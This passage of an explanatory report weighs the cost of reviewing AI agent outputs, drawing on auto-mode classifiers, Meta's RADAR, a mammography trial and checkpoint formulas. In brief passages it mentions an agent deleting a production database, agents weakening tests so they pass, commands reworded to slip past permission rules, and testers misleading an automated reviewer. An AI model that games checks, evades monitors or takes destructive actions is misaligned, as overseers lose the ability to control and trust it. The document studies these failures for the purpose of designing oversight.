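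In August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have run. Willison would rather run agents in a sandbox. OpenAI agrees that automated checks do not guarantee safety. Its automated reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached, and Trębacz and colleagues say that testers also found ways to mislead it.

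A check for ordinary mistakes can be worth having even if it isn't guaranteed to catch them all. If the mistakes are about equally harmful, a check that catches 89% of them removes 89% of the expected harm, even if nobody can predict which ones it will miss.

The argument is weaker against an attacker, who can keep looking for something the filter misses and then use it repeatedly. It is also weaker when a single miss would bankrupt the deployer. Willison's objection therefore matters most for agents that read material from strangers or have access to something irreplaceable.

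### Shared blind spots

A checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same company or are the same model. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful outputs get past both. If both always miss the same 5% and their other mistakes are independent, about 5.3% get past both, so the second checker helps much less than its 90% detection rate suggests.

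*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* cites earlier research that found language models can favour outputs like their own. Its own analysis was open to this bias because Claude 5.5 models classified some reviews that Claude 5.5 models had written.

Auto mode partly addresses this. The classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it can't adopt a mistake from there. It also has a different task. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish its work tends to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Separating the roles should help when the agent is too eager, but it won't help if both models misunderstand what a command does.

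Many companies have AI review code as well as commands. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI-written code needs checking, but that people can no longer check all of it thoroughly. In the survey Kerner reported, run by the publisher LeadDev and sponsored by CodeRabbit, 47% said that the same agents that write code also review it.

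In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms, but it can't find anything the tool missed. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so most have little idea how many defects their reviews miss. Kerner quotes an industry analyst, Paul Nashawaty, who would use AI to help review code but wouldn't let the agent that wrote it have the final say.

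Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's account of its tests, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Companies that grade their own checks

Anthropic and OpenAI produced most of the figures on their own products, and both benefit when users let agents run for longer. A vendor can choose test cases that suit its product without reporting anything false. In Vorwerck's account, Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work", but the blocks could all be mistakes, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

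To its credit, Anthropic published the 17% miss rate itself and warned that auto mode could be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. OpenAI has released its reviewer's code, so outsiders can test it. Apollo Research also kept its test cases secret, which made it harder for Anthropic to prepare for them, although Anthropic published the results and Apollo Research's account gives no figures.

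The test by Ji and colleagues is more independent and produced much worse results, but it used deliberately difficult requests. A deployer can get a better estimate by running the check on commands from its own records that staff refused or later regretted.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. It usually gives the same result every time, so a team can block any change that fails. But a test covers only those inputs. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written code, notes that two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently on untested inputs. An agent can also make a test pass by weakening it, which auto mode's rules now forbid for tests that guard security.

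*Formal proof* covers every input. A programmer states exactly what the code must do, and another program checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. For example, a proof could show that a script deletes only records more than seven years old, whatever the table contains. It would not show that seven years was the right cut-off, or stop the agent from deleting the table another way.

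Permission rules limit the agent's actions directly. Claude Code applies them before the classifier, and its "deny" rules block matching commands even if the action seems sensible. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, use these rules to forbid the most dangerous deletions.

However, most instructions are hard to turn into such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code. A classifier estimated that the program's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and a comparison with human judgements showed that even this estimate was much too high. A rule can match the wording of a command or the location of a file, but "never commit secrets" depends on what the file contains. An agent may also write a forbidden command in a form that the rule doesn't match.

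A sandbox works whatever form the command takes, because the operating system enforces the limits. If PocketOS's agent had run in a sandbox that blocked access to Railway, it could not have deleted the database, and nobody would have had to wait for a check. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the sandbox the company requires for its own staff's agents. The agents can reach expected network addresses without approval, but need it for unfamiliar ones.

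Not every product includes this protection. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which studied the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode, one of the larger ones, has no classifier or sandbox enforced by the operating system, and by default allows almost any action inside the project.

Sandboxes take effort to maintain. Anthropic points out that each new tool needs its own settings, and that any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. An agent can also do damage inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, it can delete the folder it is working in, so the user needs a copy elsewhere.

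A sandbox also can't contain an output meant to reach someone outside it, such as the furniture company's quotes to customers. A fixed rule could block any quote with two discounts almost instantly and without a clerk, but it wouldn't detect that the agent had quoted for the wrong chairs. Messages pose the same problem. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of the platform engineering team has set auto mode not to approve any Slack message or email to another person.

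## Choosing which outputs should wait

Garner Health's rule makes every message to another person wait, whether it sets a lunch date or promises a customer a refund. A deployer who can estimate the risk of each output can hold far fewer of them and still stop much of the harm.

### The threshold for a single output

The break-even rule works for one output as well as for the average one, if p and L are that output's own chance of being harmful and its own likely loss. Since p is usually tiny, the false-alarm cost is close to f·k, and the output should wait if

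p·L > (c + w·T + f·k) / d

For the furniture company's careful clerk, who catches 80% of bad quotes, the right-hand side is $5.30 / 0.8, or about $6.60. A quote that could lose $4,000 should wait if its chance of a serious mistake is above about one in 600. The threshold is about one in 6,000 for an order that could lose $40,000, and one in 60 for an order that could lose $400. So an ordinary-looking quote for a whole office building may be more worth checking than an odd-looking quote for two chairs.

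DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule for an agent that decides for itself whether to act or ask. They assume that the person it asks is always right. The agent should then act only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent should act when it is at least 75% sure. With the furniture company's figures, it would have to be 99.87% sure.

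The threshold can also be very lenient. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to a model that decides whether posts break a platform's rules. The study estimates the cost of a review from moderators' hourly pay and the cost of a mistake from the business lost when customers leave. A review costs about 64% as much as a mistake by these estimates, so a moderator who is always right should see a decision only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. An agent that asked for review whenever it was less than 90% sure would therefore ask far too often in content moderation, and far too rarely at the furniture company.

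### When the reviewer is busy

The $5.30 includes $3 for the quote's own wait. When the clerk is busy, each additional quote also makes the others wait longer. The queueing formula gives the total cost of that delay for a clerk who can read 20 quotes an hour.

| Quotes sent to the clerk per hour | Waiting cost added by the last one | Expected loss that justifies sending it | Chance of a $4,000 mistake |
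|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.10 | $4.20 | 1 in 940 |
| 15 | $4 | $7.90 | 1 in 510 |
| 18 | $20 | $28 | 1 in 140 |
| 19 | $60 | $78 | 1 in 50 |

The average unchecked quote has an expected loss of $20. At 18 quotes an hour, checking all of them is still much better than checking none, but the company would do even better if it sent the safest few unchecked.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect by weighing each minute of a reviewer's attention against the waiting it causes elsewhere. Below a certain risk, the reviewer should spend no time on a draft. Above it, review time should rise with the logarithm of the risk, because each extra minute removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If the clerk catches 80% of mistakes in three minutes, a quote that is twice as risky should get about 1.3 minutes more.

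When a reviewer's time is fixed, the best use of it is to rank outputs by the expected loss that a check prevents per minute (p·L·d divided by the minutes needed) and work down the list until the time runs out. Suppose a custom order has an expected loss of $200 and takes 40 minutes to check, while a standard quote has an expected loss of $10 and takes one minute. If a check prevents 80% of the expected loss, the standard quotes should come first, because a clerk with 40 minutes prevents a loss of $320 by checking 40 of them and $160 by checking the custom order.

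If the agent writes twice as many quotes, the clerk gets only half as far down the ranking, and quotes that the company used to check go out unread without anyone deciding that they should. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The ranking helps the company choose among these, because it shows what another reviewer would be worth. If the clerk's last minute of checking prevents a loss of $4 and a minute of a clerk's time costs 67 cents, the company should hire another clerk.

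### What to check after an automated check

Suppose the furniture company screens quotes with a program before the clerk sees them, and the program catches 89% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands. The expected loss falls from $20 per quote to $2.20. Having the clerk check every quote would then lose money, because each check costs $5.30 and would save at most $2.20 on average, even if the clerk caught every remaining mistake.

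Suppose a risk score can identify the riskiest 2% of quotes, and these account for half of the remaining loss. Out of 1,000 quotes, 20 account for $1,100 of the loss, or $55 each. Checking one of these is worth the cost if the clerk catches more than about 10% of the mistakes. The other 980 account for about $1.10 each and should go out immediately.

| Per 1,000 quotes | Cost of the clerk's checks | Remaining losses | Total |
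|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Clerk reads everything | $5,300 | $4,000 | $9,300 |
| Program only | $0 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Program, then clerk reads everything | $5,300 | $440 | $5,740 |
| Program, then clerk reads the riskiest 2% | $106 | $1,320 | $1,426 |

The table leaves out the cost of the program and assumes that the clerk catches 80% of mistakes. That rate may be too high, because the mistakes that get past a program can also be hard for people to see, as they were for Anthropic's testers.

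Checking only the riskiest 2% of quotes makes the clerk's job easier, though. At 18 quotes an hour, the clerk checks about one every three hours, so there is hardly ever a queue. The wait falls from half an hour to about three minutes and each check costs about $2.60, so the clerk needs to catch only about 5% of the mistakes for the check to be worth it. About one in 70 of the quotes the clerk sees is bad, compared with one in 1,800 of those the program lets through, so the rare-target effect should be weaker.

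### How much of the harm a score can find

That example depends on a score that finds half of the loss in 2% of the outputs, and real scores may do much worse. Meta has published figures for its Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change to a program (a "diff", Meta's name for a pull request) is to cause a serious fault that affects users. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of the score on past changes to see what share of these faults each would have stopped.

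| Changes held | Chosen at random | Statistical model then in use | Language model trained on Meta's past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

If the furniture company's score were only as good as the language model's, the expected loss from mistakes left after the automated check would be about $11.50 per quote in the riskiest 5%. The clerk would then have to catch 46% of those mistakes, instead of 10%, to justify the $5.30 cost.

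The score was still far better than the practice it replaced. Meta used to freeze large parts of its code during busy periods such as Black Friday, which held harmless changes along with harmful ones. With the score, it could hold the riskiest 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are around to repair a fault, and the riskiest half around Black Friday, when a fault would affect more users. This is consistent with the threshold formula, since L is higher at those times. Meta (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024 its engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

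A deployer can't get a good risk score just by asking a general-purpose model how risky something looks. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) studied Amazon's Prime Video, which holds all changes during live sport, although about 5% of changes cause an incident. They trained a small model on measurements of each change, such as the complexity of the code. In tests on 2,980 past changes, 149 of them risky, it caught 79% of the risky ones, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the change and a few examples, caught 78%, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky. With Claude, Amazon would have had to hold about 740 changes instead of about 130 to catch almost the same number of risky ones.

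### RADAR, Meta's system for skipping human review

Meta now also uses its score to let some changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR, and the growth in code that led to it. Within a year, the number of significant lines per change merged by people had risen by 105.9%. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If the two figures cover the same work, each developer was producing about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

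RADAR's requirements depend on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Risk score required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rewriting rule | none | engineers approve the rule once, not each change |
| AI program that makes bulk changes | safest 20% | AI review of each change |
| AI agent working from a standing instruction | safest 20%, or safest 50% with a strong record | AI review, a clean record, a daily cap |
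| Person | safest 5% by default | AI review, a suitable role, no code covered by financial reporting law |

The AI review uses a language model that reads the change itself. To approve it, the model must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Approved changes from programs and agents merge only after a veto window. A person whose change passes the checks can normally merge it at once, and a colleague reviews it later. Changes that pass a stricter set of checks don't need the later review.

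Meta keeps a separate record for each standing instruction, such as "remove unused code". To qualify, an instruction needs a minimum number of merged changes, no production incidents in the past 60 days, and few changes that engineers rejected or later reversed. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes. The caps may protect Meta better than the records. An instruction that breaks something once in 100 changes on average has a 37% chance of producing 100 changes without an incident, whereas a cap of ten changes a day limits the damage even from a fault nobody has seen.

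RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed RADAR's changes at one third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time from submitting a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower than with human review, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes the figure to mean 3.3 times as fast, or about 70% lower. The median time in review was 35% lower.

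The safety figures are weak evidence that skipping human review is safe. They compare changes that Meta selected for low risk with the changes left over, so they would look good even if RADAR's own review caught nothing. This selection can have a large effect. In the 2024 figures, which predate RADAR, the half of changes that the statistical model rated safer contained about 15% of the serious faults and the riskier half about 85%, so faults were less than a fifth as common in the safer half. RADAR then excludes sensitive code and any change its AI reviewer flags as doubtful. Selection could plausibly explain the whole difference. The rates are also shares of all 535,000 reviewed changes, including about 204,000 that RADAR did not merge.

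A deployer needs to know how many faults a human reviewer would have caught in the changes that skipped review. Adams and colleagues address this in only one sentence, in a footnote. Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own judgement after the event, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. Meta could settle the question by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers anyway and comparing the results.

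Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say that safety stayed stable, but they don't give the approval rate from before the threshold was relaxed or separate incident rates for the two periods.

Meta tested extra review on its riskiest code changes in a randomised trial, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). It took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and gave a random half of them an extra reviewer with recent experience of the code. Authors who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason. With the extra reviewer, changes received 6% more comments, authors abandoned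 13% more changes, and almost 10% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The changes took only 0.45% longer from submission to merging.

The extra review therefore added almost no delay, but its benefit is uncertain because the trial didn't count incidents. A lower score may mean that the code was safer, or that authors learned what affects the score so they could get below the threshold and avoid the extra reviewer.

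### The Swedish mammography trial

Medical researchers have tested this kind of routing much more rigorously. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly split 105,934 women into two groups. In one, an AI program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

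*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results, adding interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

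| | AI-supported group | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 without AI. Ranking by risk should produce this kind of gain.

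ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That overstates the result. The numbers were small, 82 interval cancers against 93, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial set out to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

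This is stronger evidence than RADAR's because the women were randomly assigned to a method. The two groups had nearly the same ages and medical histories, so a difference in detection is very likely due to the method. Researchers also followed the women for two years to find cancers that each method had missed, which gave a cancer that a single radiologist overlooked in a low-scoring scan a good chance of turning up. RADAR's figures include only the faults that somebody noticed and traced to a particular change.

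However, the trial doesn't show that people can stop checking low-risk outputs. Every scan was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial compared having one reader with having two and didn't test having none. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks, which may have helped them find more cancers, so routing wasn't the only difference between the groups. And the radiologists often overruled the program. They were told to call back women with the riskiest 1% of scans unless the alarm was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

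### How routing fails

A score is *calibrated* if the outputs it rates at a 1% risk turn out to be harmful 1% of the time. Calibration isn't necessary for ranking outputs, as long as their order is right, but it matters when the score is compared with a threshold based on dollar amounts. Suppose the furniture company's score is always half the true risk. A quote with a true risk of 0.3% then scores 0.15%, just below the threshold, and goes out unchecked. The company loses about $4 on average by not checking it, which is tolerable, but it loses far more when a dangerous quote scores close to zero.

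DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models could supply such estimates about themselves. Eight models, mostly small or now outdated, predicted things such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then chose whether to act on each prediction or ask a person. In 66% of the combinations of model and situation, the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were. On average, GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied an accuracy of 80%, close to its true 78%, but it underrated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overrated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments.

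Models also differed in how accurate their predictions had to be before they acted. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano waited for about 91%. These thresholds are relatively easy to correct. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how serious a mistake would be and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A small model that they trained on worked examples chose correctly almost every time if it was told how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. The deployer therefore has to measure the agent's accuracy separately for each kind of work.

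Even a well-calibrated score can become unreliable when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography program at 12 sites, where the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold had to be reset. In MASAI, the makers had set the program to give about a tenth of scans the top score, but only 7.2% got it. Updates can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a hospital that installs the update can't assume its old threshold will work the same way.

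Thresholds set as percentiles, like Meta's, hide an overall rise in risk because they rank changes only against each other. If agents start to write worse code and every change becomes twice as risky, a system that recalculates its percentiles will pass as many changes as before, with twice as many faults.

A score also can't be relied on for harms missing from its training data. Meta trained its score on code changes that had caused incidents, and had to build separate models for changes to settings, another large source of incidents at the company. In the mammography program, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had the top score, but only 45% of interval cancers did, and those are often more aggressive. At the furniture company, a score trained on past pricing mistakes would probably rate the quote with a contract term that costs $2 million as low risk, because the company has never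 seen such a term.

For harms like these, a deployer needs rules that make an output wait regardless of its score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or directed at outsiders. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, proposes a similar list for software. Most changes would merge without a human reviewer, but the exceptions include changes to the basic design, changes that cross a security boundary, and anything the team says it isn't confident about. Such lists need to stay short. Holding everything directed at outsiders, for example, would send all 18 quotes an hour back to the clerk, because every quote goes to an outsider.

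### Checking a sample of what went through

Routing mistakes are also hard to detect. The clerk sees only the quotes selected by the score, so the company learns almost nothing about the rest. If it retrains the score on the clerk's findings, the new version will miss the same kinds of errors.

Suppose the company sends 100,000 quotes and the clerk reads the riskiest 2,000. By the earlier figures, about 27 of the 98,000 unread quotes contain a serious mistake. Then the company adds a new range of desks, and the agent starts applying an old discount to them. The score rates these quotes as safe, so another 100 bad quotes go out unread. The clerk still catches 80% of the mistakes in the risky pile, so the company's records show no change, and customers who get a double discount don't complain.

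The company can find out by having the clerk also read a random 2% of the unread quotes. That sample of 1,960 would contain two or three of the bad ones, and the clerk would probably catch two. Each represents about 50 unread quotes, which suggests that roughly 100 bad quotes went out. Two could still be a coincidence, and a rarer fault would need a larger sample. The sample has to be random, because if the clerk picked quotes that looked suspicious, the desks would probably be missed again. Random selection also catches authors or agents that have learned to keep their scores low.

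The company checks these quotes to learn about the other 98%, and what it learns could lead it to move the threshold or fix the agent. The checks wouldn't be worthwhile under the break-even rule, because the expected loss on each quote is about a dollar. But the quotes can be sent before they are checked, so the only cost is the clerk's time, about $3,900, or four cents for each quote the company sends.

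Reading some ordinary outputs may also benefit the reviewers. Houck warns that code review spreads knowledge through a team and teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think, and that automating it could lose this. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the same risk at Meta. Laycock replies that teams learn more by designing and writing code together than by inspecting it once it is finished. Neither Houck nor Laycock offers a measurement that would settle this. If Houck is right, the benefit of a check is larger than p·d·L. But for a quote with a dollar of risk and a $5.30 check, the reviewer would have to learn something worth more than $4 every time, which seems unlikely after reading a thousand of the clerk's correct quotes.

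## How often to check, and checking after the fact

The furniture company's agent finishes a quote in minutes, so the clerk can check each one when it is done. An agent that works for hours on a research project has no natural stopping point like that, so its deployer has to choose how often someone should check its work. The agent can spend hours building on a mistake if the checks are too far apart, but checking too often wastes the reviewer's time.

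### The best interval between checks

Computer operators had the same problem with long calculations. A program that crashed had to start over unless the computer had saved its progress, and each save took time. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) shows how often to save.

Call the time a save takes C, the average time between failures M, and the interval between saves T. Saving costs C/T of every hour worked. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average and happens 1/M times an hour, so redoing lost work costs T/(2M). The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives

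T = √(2·C·M)

Young applied the formula to an IBM mainframe on which a program failed about every 14.7 hours and a save took 15 seconds. The best interval was 21 minutes. At that interval, saving took up about 1.2% of the machine's time and redoing lost work another 1.2%, so a ten-hour program would finish in about ten and a quarter hours. Without saves, it would have needed more than 14 hours on average, because each failure would have forced it to start over.

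Once a reviewer confirms an agent's work so far, a later failure means redoing only the work done after the review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's research agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the October estimate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

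If failures come at a constant rate, the probability that an agent works for t hours without failing is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. If agents finish 46% of three-hour tasks, M is about 3.9 hours, and Young's formula gives an interval of 68 minutes between ten-minute reviews. In March, when agents finished 23% of such tasks, M would have been about two hours and the interval 49 minutes. The interval grows with the square root of M, so an agent that fails half as often can go only about 40% longer between reviews.

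The hours here are hours of human effort, so an agent that does three hours' worth of work in 20 minutes would need a review about every eight minutes it runs.

### Where the formula's assumptions fail

Young assumed that the operator notices a failure at once. A crash is hard to miss, but an agent that has misread a dataset carries on as if nothing had happened. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out the best interval for errors that come to light only at the next check. The agent then loses the whole interval's work instead of half of it. In the same symbols, their formula is

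T = ½·(√(C² + 4·C·M) − C)

For OpenAI's agents, this shortens the interval from 68 minutes to 43. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) found that Young's formula holds approximately even when errors are detected late, but that result applies to errors that eventually reveal themselves. The delay then adds the same loss whatever the interval, so the best interval doesn't change. When only a review can reveal an error, a longer interval also means a longer delay, so the best interval is shorter.

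The exact interval between reviews matters less than it might seem. The table is based on the assumptions that a minute of the agent's work counts the same as a minute of the reviewer's time, and that only a review reveals an error.

| Interval between reviews | Total time per hour of sound work |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 125 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 43 minutes | 89 minutes |
| 68 minutes | 92 minutes |
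| 2 hours | 109 minutes |
| 3 hours | 138 minutes |

Checking at any interval between half an hour and an hour loses at most about two minutes more than checking at the best interval, so a deployer needs only a rough estimate of M.

A single value of M may also be wrong because failures probably don't come at a constant rate. If they did, agents that finish 46% of three-hour tasks should finish about 21% of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI's estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. The 46% and 35% figures would both fit if about 40% of tasks go wrong at the very start, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the request, and the others fail only once every 11 hours. If so, the deployer should check the agent's plan early, and after that a review every 76 minutes would be enough. People seem to check plans with some care, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them.

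Two data points are too few to establish this pattern, and researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. Young also knew that real failures cluster, because people often think they have fixed the cause of a failure when they haven't.

The best interval between checks also depends on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. If both kinds of task took three hours, the best interval would be about 83 minutes for watching training runs and 31 minutes for writing the code.

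Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5% of steps wrong. They tried three prices for a check, and each time the interval they had predicted to be cheapest was the cheapest in practice. However, error rates varied sharply across a chain, and the checker was a program that made no mistakes. A human reviewer who misses an error does more damage than the formula allows for, because everyone afterwards treats the faulty work as sound.

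The formula also covers only one agent at a time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Even if an agent does only as much in an hour as a person, a ten-minute review after every 43 minutes of work would take each researcher more than ten hours a day. OpenAI's researchers can't be reviewing anywhere near that much, so they must be checking less often, less thoroughly or with the help of programs.

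### Checking a chain only at its end

Agent time also costs much less than a researcher's time, which is a reason to check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) considers the extreme case, using an economic model that counts only the human's time.

In their model, a job consists of steps in a fixed order, and the AI succeeds at each step with some probability q. A person can do a step by hand, have the AI do it and check the result, or let the AI pass its result straight to the next step. A run of AI steps with a single human check at the end is a *chain*. For example, a data scientist could have an AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then read only the report. If the report is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is

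time to check the last step / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

If reviewers check only the end of a chain, adding a step adds no checking to each attempt but makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, failed work is redone and checked again, and each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time. Checking every step takes 33 minutes on average, and checking only the end takes 14. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only the end takes 80. The two take the same time when each step succeeds about 58% of the time.

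With steps that succeed 90% of the time, the person saves the most time by checking after every nine or ten steps. In general, the best interval between checks is about as long as the average run between failures. For OpenAI's agents, that would be 3.9 hours of work if only the reviewer's time counted. The best interval would fall to about an hour and 50 minutes if the agent's time cost a tenth as much as the reviewer's, and to 43 minutes if it cost the same.

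Chaining can make it worth giving the AI a step that a person does better. Suppose an AI succeeds at a difficult step 80% of the time and always succeeds at the steps before and after it. A person could do the difficult step by hand in nine minutes, while having the AI do it and checking the result would take 12.5 minutes on average. On its own, the step should stay with the person. But doing it by hand breaks the chain, so the person also has to check the steps on either side, which brings the total to 29 minutes, compared with 12.5 if the AI does all three.

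The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In an example from the paper, easy steps always succeed and take one minute to check, while hard steps nearly always fail and take five minutes to do by hand. Ten steps that alternate between easy and hard take 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers all of them and the total falls to 26 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues found that in real occupations, the steps people give to AI tend to come next to each other. This suggests that people are already chaining, although a language model worked out the order of the steps in each occupation. The finding doesn't show that the checks at the end catch the mistakes.

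The model assumes that a person always recognises a failed chain and can check a long chain as quickly as a short one. But a report can look fine even though the AI used the wrong data, and to rule that out the data scientist has to check the data. If the final check of the three-step chain takes 30 minutes instead of ten, chaining takes 41 minutes and checking every step is better again. The model also assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an agent that misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again.

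In the model, a failed attempt wastes only the time it takes to check it. But if a step sends an email or deletes a table, the harm is done before anyone reaches the end of the chain. So a chain should stop for a check before any step the deployer can't undo, even if the agent is very reliable.

### When errors build on each other

Each skipped check of an agent's work saves about the same amount of time, but one early error can invalidate all the later work that depends on it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Checking that argument before the model built on it would have saved the dependent work. Still, withdrawing a manuscript after a day does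 little harm, and checking every result before releasing any could have delayed the release by months.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much frequent checks can help. They gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each answer was needed for the next problem. When the model solved a whole chain in one attempt, it got every step right in 64 of the 70 chains. When it worked one step at a time and an automated check could reject each answer, it got every step right in all 70. When it worked step by step without the check, it did so in 65, but in that version it also had to reread the whole history at every step, which may have hurt its performance. The checked version read about two and a half times as much text as the single attempt, which is a small drawback if a wrong answer would do serious damage.

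Frequent checks can miss problems if each one covers only the latest step. OpenAI points out that when an agent runs for days or weeks, checks on individual actions no longer reveal what the agent is working toward overall. Each step may look harmless even though the steps together produce something the user would have refused. The reviewer therefore has to compare all the work so far with the original request, so each check takes longer as the run goes on.

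### Six ways to check without stopping the agent

The deployer can make any of these checks without stopping the agent. One option is to let the agent finish and delay only the effect of its work. Another is to let the work take effect and review it later. These designs differ most in what happens if nobody reviews the work.

| Design | What waits | Who must act | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
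| Staging area | the effect, until somebody releases it | a reviewer, to approve | nothing takes effect and work piles up |
| Veto window | the effect, for a fixed time | anybody who notices a problem, to stop it | the output takes effect |
| Deferred review | only the review | a reviewer, to find and repair mistakes | mistakes stay in place |
| Gradual rollout | the effect on most users | whoever compares results, to widen or reverse it | it stays small or spreads, depending on the default |
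| Log monitoring | nothing | whoever receives the alerts | the alerts change nothing |
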